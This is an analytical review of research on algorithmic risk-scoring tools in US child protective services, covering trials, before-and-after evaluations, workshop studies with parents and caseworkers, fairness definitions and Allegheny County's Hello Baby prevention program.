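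Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran the Douglas County trial. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates, but couldn't detect effects on what happened to children afterwards. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and the county assigned the score to different teams each day. A family first discussed without a score could therefore get one on its next referral, which made the comparison less clear.

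The Douglas County trial produced an unusual record of how workers talk about a score, because the county filmed some of its team meetings. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts covering 207 referrals. Only some of these referrals went to teams that could see the score. Those teams discussed the referral and reached a view before looking up the score and making a final decision.

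Scores in the middle of the scale had almost no influence. One worker called a 12 a neutral number and didn't know what it meant. Another called middling scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered foster care. That might have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the workers discussed only the score.

When a very high or low score matched what the team already thought, the workers welcomed it and moved on. When it didn't, they usually explained it away by saying that the model gave too much weight to old reports or a parent's drinking, or that it couldn't account for the current allegation. These objections were often reasonable. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. But the workers had little training in how the model worked, and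 some of their explanations were guesses. They sometimes wrongly assumed that it used parents' criminal records.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals where a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse because the report lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker argued that the child's cuts might be more than scratches, and the team reconsidered. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the same child.

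The transcripts showed no significant link between the score and the decision to investigate, which Eiermann and colleagues take as confirmation that scores rarely changed workers' minds. But Larimer County also had almost no link between scores and investigations, and children there still seem to have benefited. A score could help a team focus on the right questions without swaying its decision either way.

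The timing of the score may also explain some of the difference. Larimer teams saw it before they deliberated, when it could still influence the discussion, while Douglas teams saw it after forming an opinion, when it was easier to treat it as a confirmation or a mistake. No study has tested this directly, and the filming took place soon after the tool arrived, when the workers were still getting used to it.

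### A county where only the morning teams had scores

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied a large county in the western United States that introduced a similar tool in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the county's software, teams that met in the morning could see the score but afternoon teams couldn't. If the two sessions received similar referrals, comparing them would be almost as good as a randomized trial.

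Haim and Vaithianathan report small effects. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and sent more of the families they did take up to the gentler alternative-response track. These effects faded over time, even though teams recorded using the score more often. Workers may have learned what they could from the score, or they may have kept looking at it but stopped caring about it.

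The color of the display may also have had some influence of its own. The screen showed a color for each risk category, and Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below each boundary between categories. Investigations increased where the display changed from orange to red, although families on either side of that boundary had almost the same predicted risk. They found no effect at most of the other boundaries.

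This is much weaker evidence than the Larimer trial. Morning teams investigated 48% of their cases and afternoon teams 37%. The average risk score was the same, but the mix of allegations and callers also differed. The standard solution is to measure the gap between the two sessions before the tool was introduced and see whether it changed afterward. The abstract describes such a design, but according to the paper's discussion of limitations, unreliable time records made it impossible. The estimated drop in investigations of the lowest-risk referrals is about 4 percentage points, and it is no longer statistically significant with all the control variables included. Vaithianathan also led the team that developed the tool, though a developer who wanted good news would be unlikely to report effects that were small and faded.

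### Before and after the AFST

Nobody has run a randomized trial of the AFST, so the evidence from Allegheny County comes mostly from comparing decisions before and after the county adopted the tool. The county commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. The first, in 2019, examined whether screening trends shifted when the tool came into use. Grimon and Mills describe this evaluation and a later study by Rittenhouse and colleagues as showing smaller racial gaps in CPS actions, with less clear effects on children's welfare.

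The second evaluation looked further ahead, at what happened to children in the following six months. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a September 2023 summary, covers about 31,000 children referred before the AFST was introduced, mainly in 2015 and early 2016, and about 20,000 referred between October 2019 and March 2021. The evaluators adjusted for differences in age, race, risk score and other characteristics. They also followed children in the most serious referrals, which the tool shouldn't affect because the county must investigate them all.

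The chance of an investigation rose by only 2 percentage points overall, but screeners investigated fewer low-risk children and substantially more high-risk ones. The county wanted this shift, and no similar shift happened in Larimer County. Repeat referrals within six months fell for all but the highest-risk children, while they rose in the comparison group. Removals after an investigation also fell.

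It is difficult to say how much of this the AFST caused. The county changed other policies over the same years, and the summary consistently credits the tool together with these "surrounding policy and practice changes". For example, the share of investigated children whose families had a case opened for services fell by 20%, but it also fell by 18.4% in the comparison group, so Allegheny County DHS attributes the decline to other changes. The pandemic also overlapped with about a year of the 17-month period after the tool's introduction. The comparison group helps correct for this, but school closures may have affected reports of truancy or neglect differently from reports of serious abuse.

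The evaluators also found smaller gaps between Black and white children. The gap in investigations fell by 32%, the gap in cases opened by 92%, and the gap in removals within six months by 100%, though only the result for cases opened is marked as statistically significant. Rittenhouse and colleagues used a different method and estimated reductions of 46% for investigations, 91% for cases opened and 73% for removals within three months, all significant.

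The county's summary overstates the agreement between these two studies and the Colorado trial by calling it "striking alignment." The two studies use records from the same county, so the same local changes could have affected both. The summary also lists a significant reduction in hospitalization gaps in Colorado, which Grimon and Mills no longer report. And a smaller gap isn't always an improvement, since a county can narrow it by investigating more white families who don't need a visit.

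### When workers override the score

After the AFST launched, the county discovered that a glitch had caused the software to miscalculate some of the inputs, so screeners had sometimes seen an incorrect score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), some of the earliest research on the tool, used the glitch to examine whether workers can tell when the score is wrong. It found that screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Screeners could still read the family's records for themselves, which probably helped. Most of the errors were mild, so the study can't show how screeners would respond to a tool with severe errors.

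Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what screeners in Allegheny County decided with what would have happened if the county had followed the AFST alone. The score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The actual gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the score left out.

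The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' main answer is that it has never let the tool decide. It says screeners can always treat the score as one part of a wider assessment of risk, so a county that blindly follows the AFST is hypothetical. In the developers' research, Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compared racial gaps before and after the tool was introduced, and found that they were smaller with it. Both findings can be true, because workers with a score may treat families more equally than workers without one, and also more equally than decisions based on the score alone would.

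Grimon and Mills used the Larimer data to simulate a rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without a score. Even under assumptions that favored it, the rule would not clearly have protected children better than teams that could see the score and were free to ignore it.

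They also considered a milder rule that would require an investigation for the highest scores. Later harm among screened-out children who scored 20 was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, so a required visit might have helped many of them. It was only 0.1 above average when teams could see the score. Those teams already seemed to be identifying most of the children such a rule was meant to protect.

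Overriding a score well takes experience, and CPS agencies have high staff turnover. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to investigate, even for families with the same score. This doesn't prove the senior workers were right, but an agency that relies on its staff to correct the tool may become less able to do so as the people who learned the job without it retire or resign.

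### Why the findings differ

*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024), the least favorable large study, used records of more than a million investigations in 121 counties. After counties adopted predictive tools, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often for Black and Hispanic children but more often for high-risk and low-income children. Later confirmations of maltreatment did not fall, although preventing maltreatment is one of the main reasons for having a tool. The effects varied by county.

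The results conflict partly because counties use scores differently. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that the tools in Eiermann's study were used after a referral had been screened in, when an investigator can already visit the home and gather new information. A score may add less at that point than when a team has only a phone report and some old files. Practice also varies at screening, where Allegheny County has its high-risk protocol and Larimer County left the whole decision to its teams. That difference may help explain why high-risk families got more investigations in Allegheny but not in Larimer.

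The choice of outcome matters just as much. Grimon and Mills found a fall in hospital visits but no equivalent fall in repeat referrals, so they would have reported no clear benefit if they had looked only at referrals. Repeat referrals from the police fell by 12.5% and those from educators rose by 7.6%, though either change could be due to chance. Repeat referrals depend on who sees the child and decides to call. Confirmed maltreatment is ambiguous too, since a tool that directs investigators to the right homes could raise the number of confirmed cases while making children safer. Hospital records avoid some of these problems, but they miss neglect that never brings a child to a doctor.

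Some of the remaining disagreement comes from study design. Before-and-after studies can cover tens of thousands of children, but their results also reflect new policies, new managers and a pandemic. Randomized trials avoid this problem, but the Larimer trial was barely large enough to detect an effect on injuries and far too small to determine the effect on Black children. Linking the Northampton trial to hospital records would be a good next test, because that trial involved a similar number of referrals and its supervisors acted on the high scores, unlike the Larimer teams.

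## How parents and workers were asked about the tools, and what they objected to

A predictive tool might reduce injuries and still be unwelcome to the families it scores and the workers who use it. Two research groups have held workshops to find out what people with experience of CPS think of such tools. One group asked how agencies should use them and the other asked whether agencies should use them at all, and the two groups received very different advice.

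### Asking how agencies should use a tool

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops with 83 people, including families involved with CPS, agency employees and service providers. Two of the five authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had helped build the AFST. According to Stapleton and colleagues, the researchers worked with a CPS agency that was developing a model, and they asked participants about scenarios involving particular design choices. CSDA's *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, a project page from Vaithianathan's research centre, describes the aim as finding out whether the community could inform guidelines for "trusted use" of algorithms, which presupposes that agencies will use them.

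One scenario concerned a young mother. In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, a talk on this research, Chouldechova (2020) said participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they saw it as a threat to say that mothers like the one in the scenario had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child to foster care, and as a bigger threat to say 4 in 5. They completely opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

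Brown and colleagues concluded that people were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the system, and recommended more transparency and better communication. That advice is hard to follow in the young mother's case, because the most transparent offer would include her odds and explain where they came from, which participants disliked. An agency could easily conclude that it should offer the home visit without mentioning the model. If parents are afraid because CPS can take their children, better wording probably won't reassure them much.

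Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) note in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* that the families and workers in Brown's workshops saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms, but worried about bias and wanted a person to stay involved in decisions.

### Asking whether the tools should exist

Stapleton and colleagues worked independently of any agency and held seven Zoom workshops of four to seven people each. They paid participants $50 for a 90-minute session and two short surveys. They recruited 23 people by emailing a form to contacts in CPS and schools of social work, who passed it on to others (snowball recruitment). Another 13 came through an organization for affected parents in the Northeast. One person attended only part of a workshop, so the final count is 35.

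Fourteen participants were impacted parents, meaning CPS had investigated them or removed a child. Twenty worked for a CPS agency or had trained in child social work, and some people belonged to both groups. The rest included attorneys, a teacher and two doctoral students who studied public algorithms. At least four of the professionals said CPS had investigated them too. Leaders of the parents' organization helped to run two workshops that were for impacted parents only. In a mixed workshop, a parent might have had to criticize CPS in front of a caseworker.

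Each workshop began with a 10-minute explanation of how agencies build and use predictive models. Participants then discussed three questions for an hour: what an ideal system for protecting children should achieve, what the pros and cons of the models are, and what workers and interventions should be like in an ideal system. In the last 20 minutes, participants each wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or CPS and shared two of them. The group then made a joint list, but didn't have to agree on everything in it.

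The researchers transcribed the 10.5 hours of recordings, attached more than 1,000 short labels to passages, and grouped the labels into themes. This method is useful for learning what people object to and why, but it doesn't reliably show how common each objection is, because some participants may have agreed with a point without saying so. The groups also influenced each other, because participants typed comments into shared documents that the researchers didn't clear between workshops. Agreement between groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if later groups hadn't seen the earlier comments.

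### More surveillance and no more support

Parents and workers agreed more often than the researchers had expected. Both groups said CPS tends to punish families when it should support them. One caseworker said a mother on welfare in California might get $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in the caseworker's county got at least $1,000.

One mother called a domestic violence hotline for help, and CPS responded by investigating her and removing her child. She said a predictive model would do nothing to support families and would bring more monitoring to Black, Brown and poor communities. Another parent described a visit in which CPS workers stripped a child naked and searched the cabinets. The heads of two private agencies, the head of a parent advocacy group and a CPS field director thought the models would encourage CPS to process more cases and intervene more. Several participants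 said they would welcome greater efficiency if it got families out of the system faster.

The trials only partly support this fear. Scores led to more services and removals for the highest-risk children in Northampton County, but not to more investigations in Larimer County. Whether a tool leads to more intervention seems to depend on how the agency uses it.

The complaint about support is harder to answer. A score can help a screener decide where to send an investigator, but it doesn't pay for childcare or heating. The Larimer results suggest that a score can still benefit children by reducing injuries. Participants couldn't have considered those results, because the trial ended only three months before Stapleton and colleagues published their paper.

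### Records that reflect the agency

One agency head, who had been in foster care, argued that if a family has had six cases, CPS has failed to help it six times. She said the records measure the system and that we can learn nothing from them about the people. This is a serious objection to models that rely heavily on past CPS involvement, as Larimer County's does, but it goes too far, because scores built from those records also predict hospital visits. It is more convincing to argue that a family CPS repeatedly investigates without helping may get a higher score because of CPS's own failures.

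Participants also expected the data to reflect old prejudices. Several said that CPS stigmatizes poverty and that models built on government records would help justify this. One parent gave the example of someone who needs welfare after their partner leaves and is stigmatized for it. Ten people objected to using demographics or zip codes. A mother said it was unfair to assume she would have a CPS case because six out of ten of her neighbors had had one.

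These objections apply to some models more than others. The AFST doesn't use race, for example, but its Version 2 used a poverty rate and the mother's age, so a family's circumstances could raise its score.

Ten participants, including some of the same people, wanted the models, and CPS generally, to focus on a family's strengths. A father said the models take too little account of what parents do to keep a child safe. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) reports that participants in earlier design workshops, apparently Brown's, also disliked decisions based on families' deficits. This is hard to fix because government databases record events like a night in jail but usually not the help a family gets, such as a grandmother looking after the children every evening.

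Some participants doubted that a score would reduce bias, because workers could still use their own discretion. Several people also opposed leaving the decision entirely to a model. One of the doctoral students thought that letting a caseworker override the tool might bring bias back in, but that handing the whole decision to the tool would be worse. Evidence from Allegheny County is somewhat reassuring about discretion, because screeners there narrowed the racial gap that the score alone would have produced.

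### Blame for workers and another fight for parents

Two CPS workers, a CPS manager and an attorney worried about what would happen to a worker who disagreed with a score. If a screener turns away a referral with a score of 19 and the child later dies, people will ask why the screener ignored the warning. Workers who expect that question may start following high scores to protect themselves, even when they have good reasons not to.

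The Colorado studies found little sign of this, because teams in both counties often went against high scores. But both tools were fairly new, and a child's death could quickly change whether workers feel free to disagree with a score.

The mother who had called the domestic violence hotline said that with a risk score, she would have to fight a computer system as well as the agency. She also didn't want CPS to blame the computer for the number of Black children in foster care, since people program computers and decide how to use them. Another parent feared that a high score would embolden workers and police to behave like "attack dogs."

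Parents have reason to worry about whether they can contest a score. A family in Allegheny County can't find out its score, and even a parent who suspects a mistake in the records has little chance to challenge it before an investigator arrives.

### The case for using a tool in the meantime

Some participants were open to the models. A licensing official, whom CPS had once investigated, said that ending discrimination would take larger reforms, which wouldn't happen overnight. Until then, she thought a model with the right data could reduce subjective bias in everyday decisions. A CPS administrator, a CPS project manager and the head of a private services agency held similar views. All four spoke from professional roles, and the study doesn't list any of them among its 14 impacted parents. One of those parents thought models might lead to fairer decisions if they reflected a better understanding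 of parents.

The disagreement is partly about how a tool affects the chances of reform. If reform would proceed at the same pace either way, a modest improvement now is worth having. Opponents expected a tool to entrench the practices they wanted to end. If they were right, a small benefit now might delay a larger one. The trials can't settle this because they measured what happened to children over a fairly short period, not how agencies changed over many years.

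### What would make a score fair

An agency that adopts a tool has to decide what makes a score fair. Cheng and colleagues asked eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four parents. Each participant received $30 for a session of about 90 minutes and explored artificial records based on Allegheny County's data. The researchers asked about three common definitions of fairness, applying each to five characteristics: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's gender.

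| Definition | What it requires | Share of answers in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | The model ignores the characteristic | 41.7% |
| Statistical parity | The model labels the same share of each group high risk | 43.3% |
| Equalized odds | The model has the same rate of false alarms, and the same rate of missed cases, in each group | 66.7% |

Equalized odds and statistical parity can conflict. Suppose there are two groups of 100 families, with 20 dangerous homes in the first group and 10 in the second. In each group, a model flags half of the dangerous homes and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 18 families in the first group (10 + 8) and 14 in the second (5 + 9). The model meets equalized odds because its error rates are the same for both groups, but it fails statistical parity because it flags a larger share of the first group.

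Participants mostly liked equalized odds because they wanted the model to be accurate for everyone, though some refused to make it less accurate for one group to match another. They split evenly over both unawareness and statistical parity for race. Some thought that a model with information about race would reinforce discrimination, while others thought the information could help correct for discrimination.

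The percentages are only a rough guide to what these 12 people believed. Some thought they were being asked whether a fair model must meet the definition, and others thought they were being asked whether an agency should force a model to meet it. They also disagreed about individual cases. They compared 14 pairs and were unanimous about only one, in which one child was the subject of a more serious allegation.

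In practice, developers usually have to check a model's predictions against placements, so a model could satisfy equalized odds and still be harsher on Black families if CPS removes their children more readily. Participants in the study were also asked how to make a model fair, so their support for equalized odds doesn't mean that they wanted CPS to use one.

### How many people were opposed

Stapleton and colleagues gave participants nearly the same survey before and after each workshop. Of the 32 people who responded, 19 disagreed that predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six didn't trust CPS to make unbiased decisions, and one did.

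The figure of 19 is somewhat doubtful. According to the paper's appendix, almost nobody's answers changed between the two surveys, yet "only 19 participants' responses" on this question moved from neutral to disagreement or strong disagreement. Nineteen is more than half of those who responded, so the two statements are inconsistent.

On the literal reading, the 19–5–8 split can't come from the survey before the workshop, because only eight people would have been neutral, too few for 19 to have moved from that position. If it comes from the survey after the workshop, 27 people must have started out neutral, 5 in favor and none opposed. It would be strange for everyone who opposed the tools to have formed that view during a 90-minute session.

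Most participants said the workshop barely changed their views, and nobody changed their answer to a very similar question about whether the tools could help CPS make more equitable decisions. The workshop could still have turned 19 people against the tools on one question, since people often have no opinion about a technology until somebody explains it. But it would be odd for that to happen without anyone changing their answer to the similar question.

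A wording error is more likely. The paper identifies participants by number, so the sentence may originally have referred to participant 19, a CPS worker. That would explain the word "only," but the answers changed to "either" of two options, which suggests more than one person. Alternatively, a few people may have changed their answers, and the writer mistakenly inserted the total number of opponents. The paper doesn't list each person's answers before and after the workshop, which would show what happened.

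If it was a slip, most opponents were already against the tools before they took part, perhaps because of what they had seen of CPS, and how the researchers recruited them is especially important. If the literal reading is right, the result depends more on how the researchers explained the tools and what the other participants said.

Under either reading, the survey question was narrower than whether the tools should exist. A person could doubt that a tool would improve outcomes without wanting to ban it. The survey may also understate opposition among parents, because the three people who didn't respond all appear to be impacted parents. One of them said in a workshop that agencies should get rid of the models completely.

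### Who took part and who was missing

The researchers wrote in their recruitment email that they wanted to identify people's "concerns" about predictive technologies, which probably appealed more to critics than to people content with the technologies. Snowball recruitment can add to this effect, since people tend to pass invitations to others who share their views. Ten of the 14 impacted parents were parent advocates, trained other parents or advocates, or ran an advocacy group. They probably knew far more about CPS than most parents do, but they may also have been more critical of it.

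The sample was narrow in other ways. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, and only one reported living in a rural area. Of the 11 impacted parents whose demographic details are available, ten were women and none described themselves as white. This doesn't make the objections wrong, but it makes 19 out of 32 a poor estimate of the share of parents or CPS workers who oppose the tools.

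The researchers may have influenced the answers too. They acknowledge that the lead author, who ran every workshop, is a white man, while many of the participants were Black and Latina mothers. Some participants openly distrusted the team. One, a psychologist and attorney, suspected that the models' inventors were behind the study and wanted to prepare answers to their critics. The researchers had told participants that no agency was involved. The suspicion was still plausible, because two of the AFST's developers had co-written the earlier workshop study, and Chouldechova was an author of both studies.

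The most important gap in these studies is that none of them interviewed children. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, and their participants included only one former foster youth and one adoptee. Someone whom CPS left in a violent home as a child might worry more about missed danger than a parent who was needlessly investigated would. For ethical reasons, Cheng and colleagues didn't interview children either, and they avoided parents who had dealt with CPS in Allegheny County. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a later study at one agency, covered only caseworkers and called for research with parents, foster parents and foster children.

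For *Co-producing an intervention to prevent mental health problems in children and young people*, researchers in North East England interviewed 23 people aged 11 to 21 who were in contact with child welfare services. The researchers let them choose from four short hypothetical cases, so that a conversation about a sensitive subject could begin with somebody else's situation. A similar method might work for asking teenagers in foster care when a report should lead to a visit, and whether a risk score should have any part in that decision.

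## What participants proposed instead of the tools

Workshop participants suggested other ways to deal with the problems that lead agencies to adopt predictive models, such as biased decisions, inexperienced staff and too many referrals. Some proposals would change CPS's workforce, laws or budget. Others would keep the data but use it to study CPS, to advise the people who report families, or to offer families help.

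### Changes to workers, laws and money

Stapleton and colleagues give the participant numbers of the people who raised each idea and list everyone's role separately. Matching the two lists produces these counts:

| Proposal | Problem it was meant to solve | Impacted parents (of 14) | Other participants (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More selective hiring | Poor or biased decisions | 3 | 3 |
| More diverse hiring | Racial bias | 0 | 3 |
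| Closer supervision | Inexperienced workers | 0 | 2 |
| Better training | Poor decisions | 1 | 5 |
| Team decisions | One worker's bias | 0 | 6 |
| Smaller caseloads, more time, better pay | Rushed decisions and staff turnover | 1 | 3 |
| Changes in law and policy | Bias in the rules themselves | 2 | 5 |
| Money for families | Poverty and lack of support | 4 | 5 |
| Checklists or practice models | Decisions based on hunches | 0 | 4 |
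| Abolition of CPS | Harm from the system as a whole | 0 | 4 |

These are counts of the participants who brought up each idea, not votes. The researchers left out some themes unrelated to predictive models, so participants may have proposed other reforms.

One parent advocate said agencies should stop recruiting people straight out of college who have no children or "real life experience." Three professionals wanted more diverse staff. One of them, a caseworker, said many white social workers know nothing of the suffering of the people they serve. These requests differ, since a 22-year-old Black graduate without children would meet only the second.

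An attorney and a retired CPS administrator wanted closer supervision for new staff. Others asked for smaller caseloads and better pay, partly because fewer workers would then quit. An agency that keeps its trained staff has fewer new workers to supervise, so these proposals support each other. Smaller caseloads also address Allegheny County's first reason for adopting its tool, the volume of calls, because a screener with fewer referrals has more time to read each family's records.

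One CPS worker thought models were unnecessary because good social workers already know which of their cases are high risk. That may be true of a caseworker who visits a family every month, but it is less convincing for a hotline screener who has never met the family. Before Allegheny County had a tool, its screeners turned away one in four of the children who would have scored highest.

Some participants thought better workers wouldn't be enough, because much of the bias came from laws and policies that every worker has to apply. They wanted to change the rules on mandated reporting, and one parent wanted to repeal the Adoption and Safe Families Act, a 1997 federal law that sets deadlines for moving children from long-term foster care toward adoption. The table slightly understates the interest in legal change because it omits the head of a parent advocacy group, who said many old laws target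 low-income Brown and Black families, and the head of a services agency, who wanted new reporting rules.

The mother who had called the domestic violence hotline said the money that goes to model developers could pay for housing. Allegheny County paid its developers more than $1 million, according to Stapleton and colleagues, and an agency also has to train workers to use a tool. But $1 million divided among the county's 15,768 referrals in 2017 is about $63 each, so canceling a model would free very little money per family. Participants also proposed giving families money that now pays for CPS services, which could be much more.

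Only three of the 14 impacted parents suggested changing workers or how they make decisions, compared with 11 of the 21 other participants, so the claim that parents preferred better caseworkers to a model is only partly right. Four parents suggested money. These small numbers depend heavily on two parents, who account for eight of the 11 parent entries in the table.

The groups of parents and workers also overlapped. CPS had once investigated the caseworker who criticized white social workers. That caseworker supported selective hiring, diverse hiring, team decisions and better working conditions. CPS had also investigated an administrator who wanted better training. The table counts both as "other participants" because they didn't describe themselves as impacted parents. Two of the three parents who brought up hiring had experience or education in child social work.

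### Where the proposals conflicted

Four professionals suggested checklists or practice models, and seven criticized them, including one of the four. That person, the head of a private agency, liked practice models such as Signs of Safety because their concrete questions discourage workers from acting on a hunch. Critics said these tools had their own biases and that workers often manipulated them to get the result they wanted. One caseworker had learned in training to override a checklist when a family's strengths offset the risk, but admitted to overriding it "all the time" to escalate cases.

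Three participants thought training and accountability could fix this. A family therapist preferred tools that make people think, such as a suicide questionnaire whose answers help a team decide what to do next. The retired administrator said the case for predictive models sounded just like the earlier case for Structured Decision Making, and that ideas in child welfare tend to come back every decade or so. If so, there is reason to doubt the promises made for models, but that doesn't mean agencies should go back to checklists.

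Most of the disagreement about diverse hiring comes from outside the workshops. Stapleton and colleagues cite the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who argues that diverse or "culturally sensitive" workers don't resolve racial harms. This would make sense if most of the harm comes from rules that any worker must follow, but who is hired should matter more if it comes from workers' own judgments.

Participants disagreed about whether to abolish CPS. At the end of one workshop, all four participants, who worked in or around the system, agreed that the best solution was to abolish CPS and start again. CPS had investigated two of them. Several impacted parents who were very critical of CPS wanted it to become much smaller and better instead.

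Participants' views of CPS didn't predict their views of the models. One parent wanted to reform CPS but abolish the models, while a CPS field director and a project manager wanted to abolish CPS but keep the models. "I just think that there's a place for the tools," one of them said.

### Using the data to judge the agency

Twelve participants, including four affected parents, wanted to use data to evaluate CPS and the people and services connected with it, such as caseworkers, foster homes and those who report families. More participants proposed this than any proposal in the table. An attorney said the models "could just as easily be measuring the extent of racism" or surveillance as a family's risk.

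Some participants wanted to study families who had successfully fought CPS, so that other parents could learn from them. Others wanted data to help parent advocates check an agency's claims about a parent. The head of the private agency said a fair assessment would need to include which worker a family had, what help it received and how much.

Judging workers from records raises some of the same problems as judging parents. Suppose two investigators each handle 50 cases, and one recommends removing ten children while the other recommends removing three. The first may be too quick to separate families, or a supervisor may give that investigator the most serious cases. To tell the difference, an agency would have to compare cases with similar levels of danger, which it can't observe directly. A risk score might help with that comparison, even if screeners never saw it.

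A CPS administrator and a CPS worker suggested a tool to help mandated reporters, such as teachers, decide whether to call the hotline or first contact an organization that could help the family. If a child came to school in dirty clothes, the family might get a laundry voucher instead of an investigation. But the tool could also steer a teacher away from reporting a child in danger, and CPS would then have no referral to screen. Teachers would still have a legal duty to report suspected abuse, so following the tool's advice would be risky unless the law changed too.

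### Using a model to offer help

Stapleton and colleagues list five participants who suggested using models to direct resources to families. None of the five described themselves as impacted parents. The head of the private agency suggested a version that wouldn't score families. The idea was to find the three zip codes with the most CPS involvement and get large local companies to create living-wage jobs there.

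Others worried that more help would bring more surveillance. A caseworker said people who have more contact with public systems "get reported on constantly." A parent said communities hide their struggles instead of asking for help. The administrator thought "high need" might be a more acceptable label than "high risk," but other participants disliked any label that came from a model.

Allegheny County has tried this approach since September 2020 through Hello Baby, a voluntary program for families with children under three. Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023) reports that almost 80% of the county's deaths and near-deaths from abuse and neglect between 2009 and 2016 involved children in this age group. In about half of these cases, nobody had reported the family beforehand, so there was no referral for the AFST to score.

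The program's model scores families about six weeks after a birth. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues built it from the records of 52,520 children born between 2012 and 2015, as they describe in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (2025). The model uses birth records and county data on matters such as past CPS involvement, homelessness and criminal justice to predict whether CPS will remove the child before age three. The developers left out health records because the county has them only for people who use publicly funded care.

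The model sorts families into three tiers. According to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of a federal evaluation, families who score 19 or 20 can get intensive support from social workers and family coaches, and temporary help with rent or childcare. Neighborhood family centers contact those who score 17 or 18. Every other family with a newborn can use the program's phone and text services. In 2023 the county added a second model for families referred by hospitals, so that staff no longer had to wait for the birth record.

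The developers report an AUC of 0.93 for Hello Baby's model, compared with 0.76 for Version 2 of the AFST. The comparison favors Hello Baby because its model ranks all newborns, including many from families with no sign of trouble, while the AFST ranks only reported families. The 5% of children with the highest scores included 54% of those whom CPS later removed, but about 80% of that top group were not removed.

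Simpler rules were worse than the model at identifying children at high risk. Children with the top 5% of the model's risk scores were 5.5 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. When the developers instead selected teenage mothers, or a random group of families on Medicaid, the ratio was only about 3. This is good evidence that the model identifies families in serious difficulty, but it doesn't show that the program helps them.

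Mistakes matter less here than at the hotline. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue that before building a system, designers should ask whether the accuracy they can realistically achieve is good enough for the task. For example, a voicemail transcript is useful with a few errors, but a court transcript has to be almost perfect. They note that criticism of models that predict maltreatment has encouraged a move toward lower-risk, preventive systems. By their test, Hello Baby is easier to justify than the AFST, because families can turn down diapers they don't need but can't refuse a referral for an unnecessary investigation.

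### Whether parents can trust the offer

That argument works only if the offer of help is separate from CPS. On its *Hello Baby* page, Allegheny County calls the program "unaffiliated with child protective services," and outside organizations provide most of the services. But Allegheny County DHS runs both Hello Baby and CPS, and its *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) presents the program as one of the department's main successes in reducing foster care placements. A parent could reasonably doubt that the program is separate from CPS.

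The county asked two outside ethicists to review the plan. One, Michael Veale of University College London, recommended a pledge to use the model only for voluntary help. The county promised in Allegheny County DHS's *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) never to use the scores when screening or investigating a report. It conceded that a caseworker might guess a family's risk level from the services the family used, but said this was less of a problem because families could also join by other routes.

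Veale also warned that the program could generate more records about the families it targeted. The county called this a "valid concern" and said it might exclude prevention services from its data, but cited research suggesting that any surveillance effect was trivial. It planned to keep the scores permanently in its data warehouse for research. The pledge therefore depends on future officials honoring it, which is why some workshop participants wanted strict legal limits on repurposing data or tools.

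Critics also questioned how voluntary the program was. TalkPoverty (2019) pointed out that several of the data sources disproportionately cover low-income people and people of color. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, replied that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish." Parents must agree before they receive services, but the county scores them unless they opt out. A mother who overlooks the opt-out postcard in the days after giving birth hasn't really chosen to take part.

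If parents ask how they got on the list, outreach workers have a script from Allegheny County DHS (2020) for explaining that staff see only names and contact details, and that a model estimates how likely the family is to become involved with the child welfare system. This is more open than just offering a home visit, but participants in the earlier workshops on a young mother's case had disliked this kind of explanation.

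This fear appears even in the county's own stories. One new mother, Latasha, told hospital staff that she was struggling with food and childcare, then worried that they might take her children away. Two weeks later she received a gift basket with a note about Hello Baby, which went on to help her with counseling and rent. The county also reports that clients uniformly felt safe asking for help, but those clients wouldn't have included parents who were too frightened to enroll.

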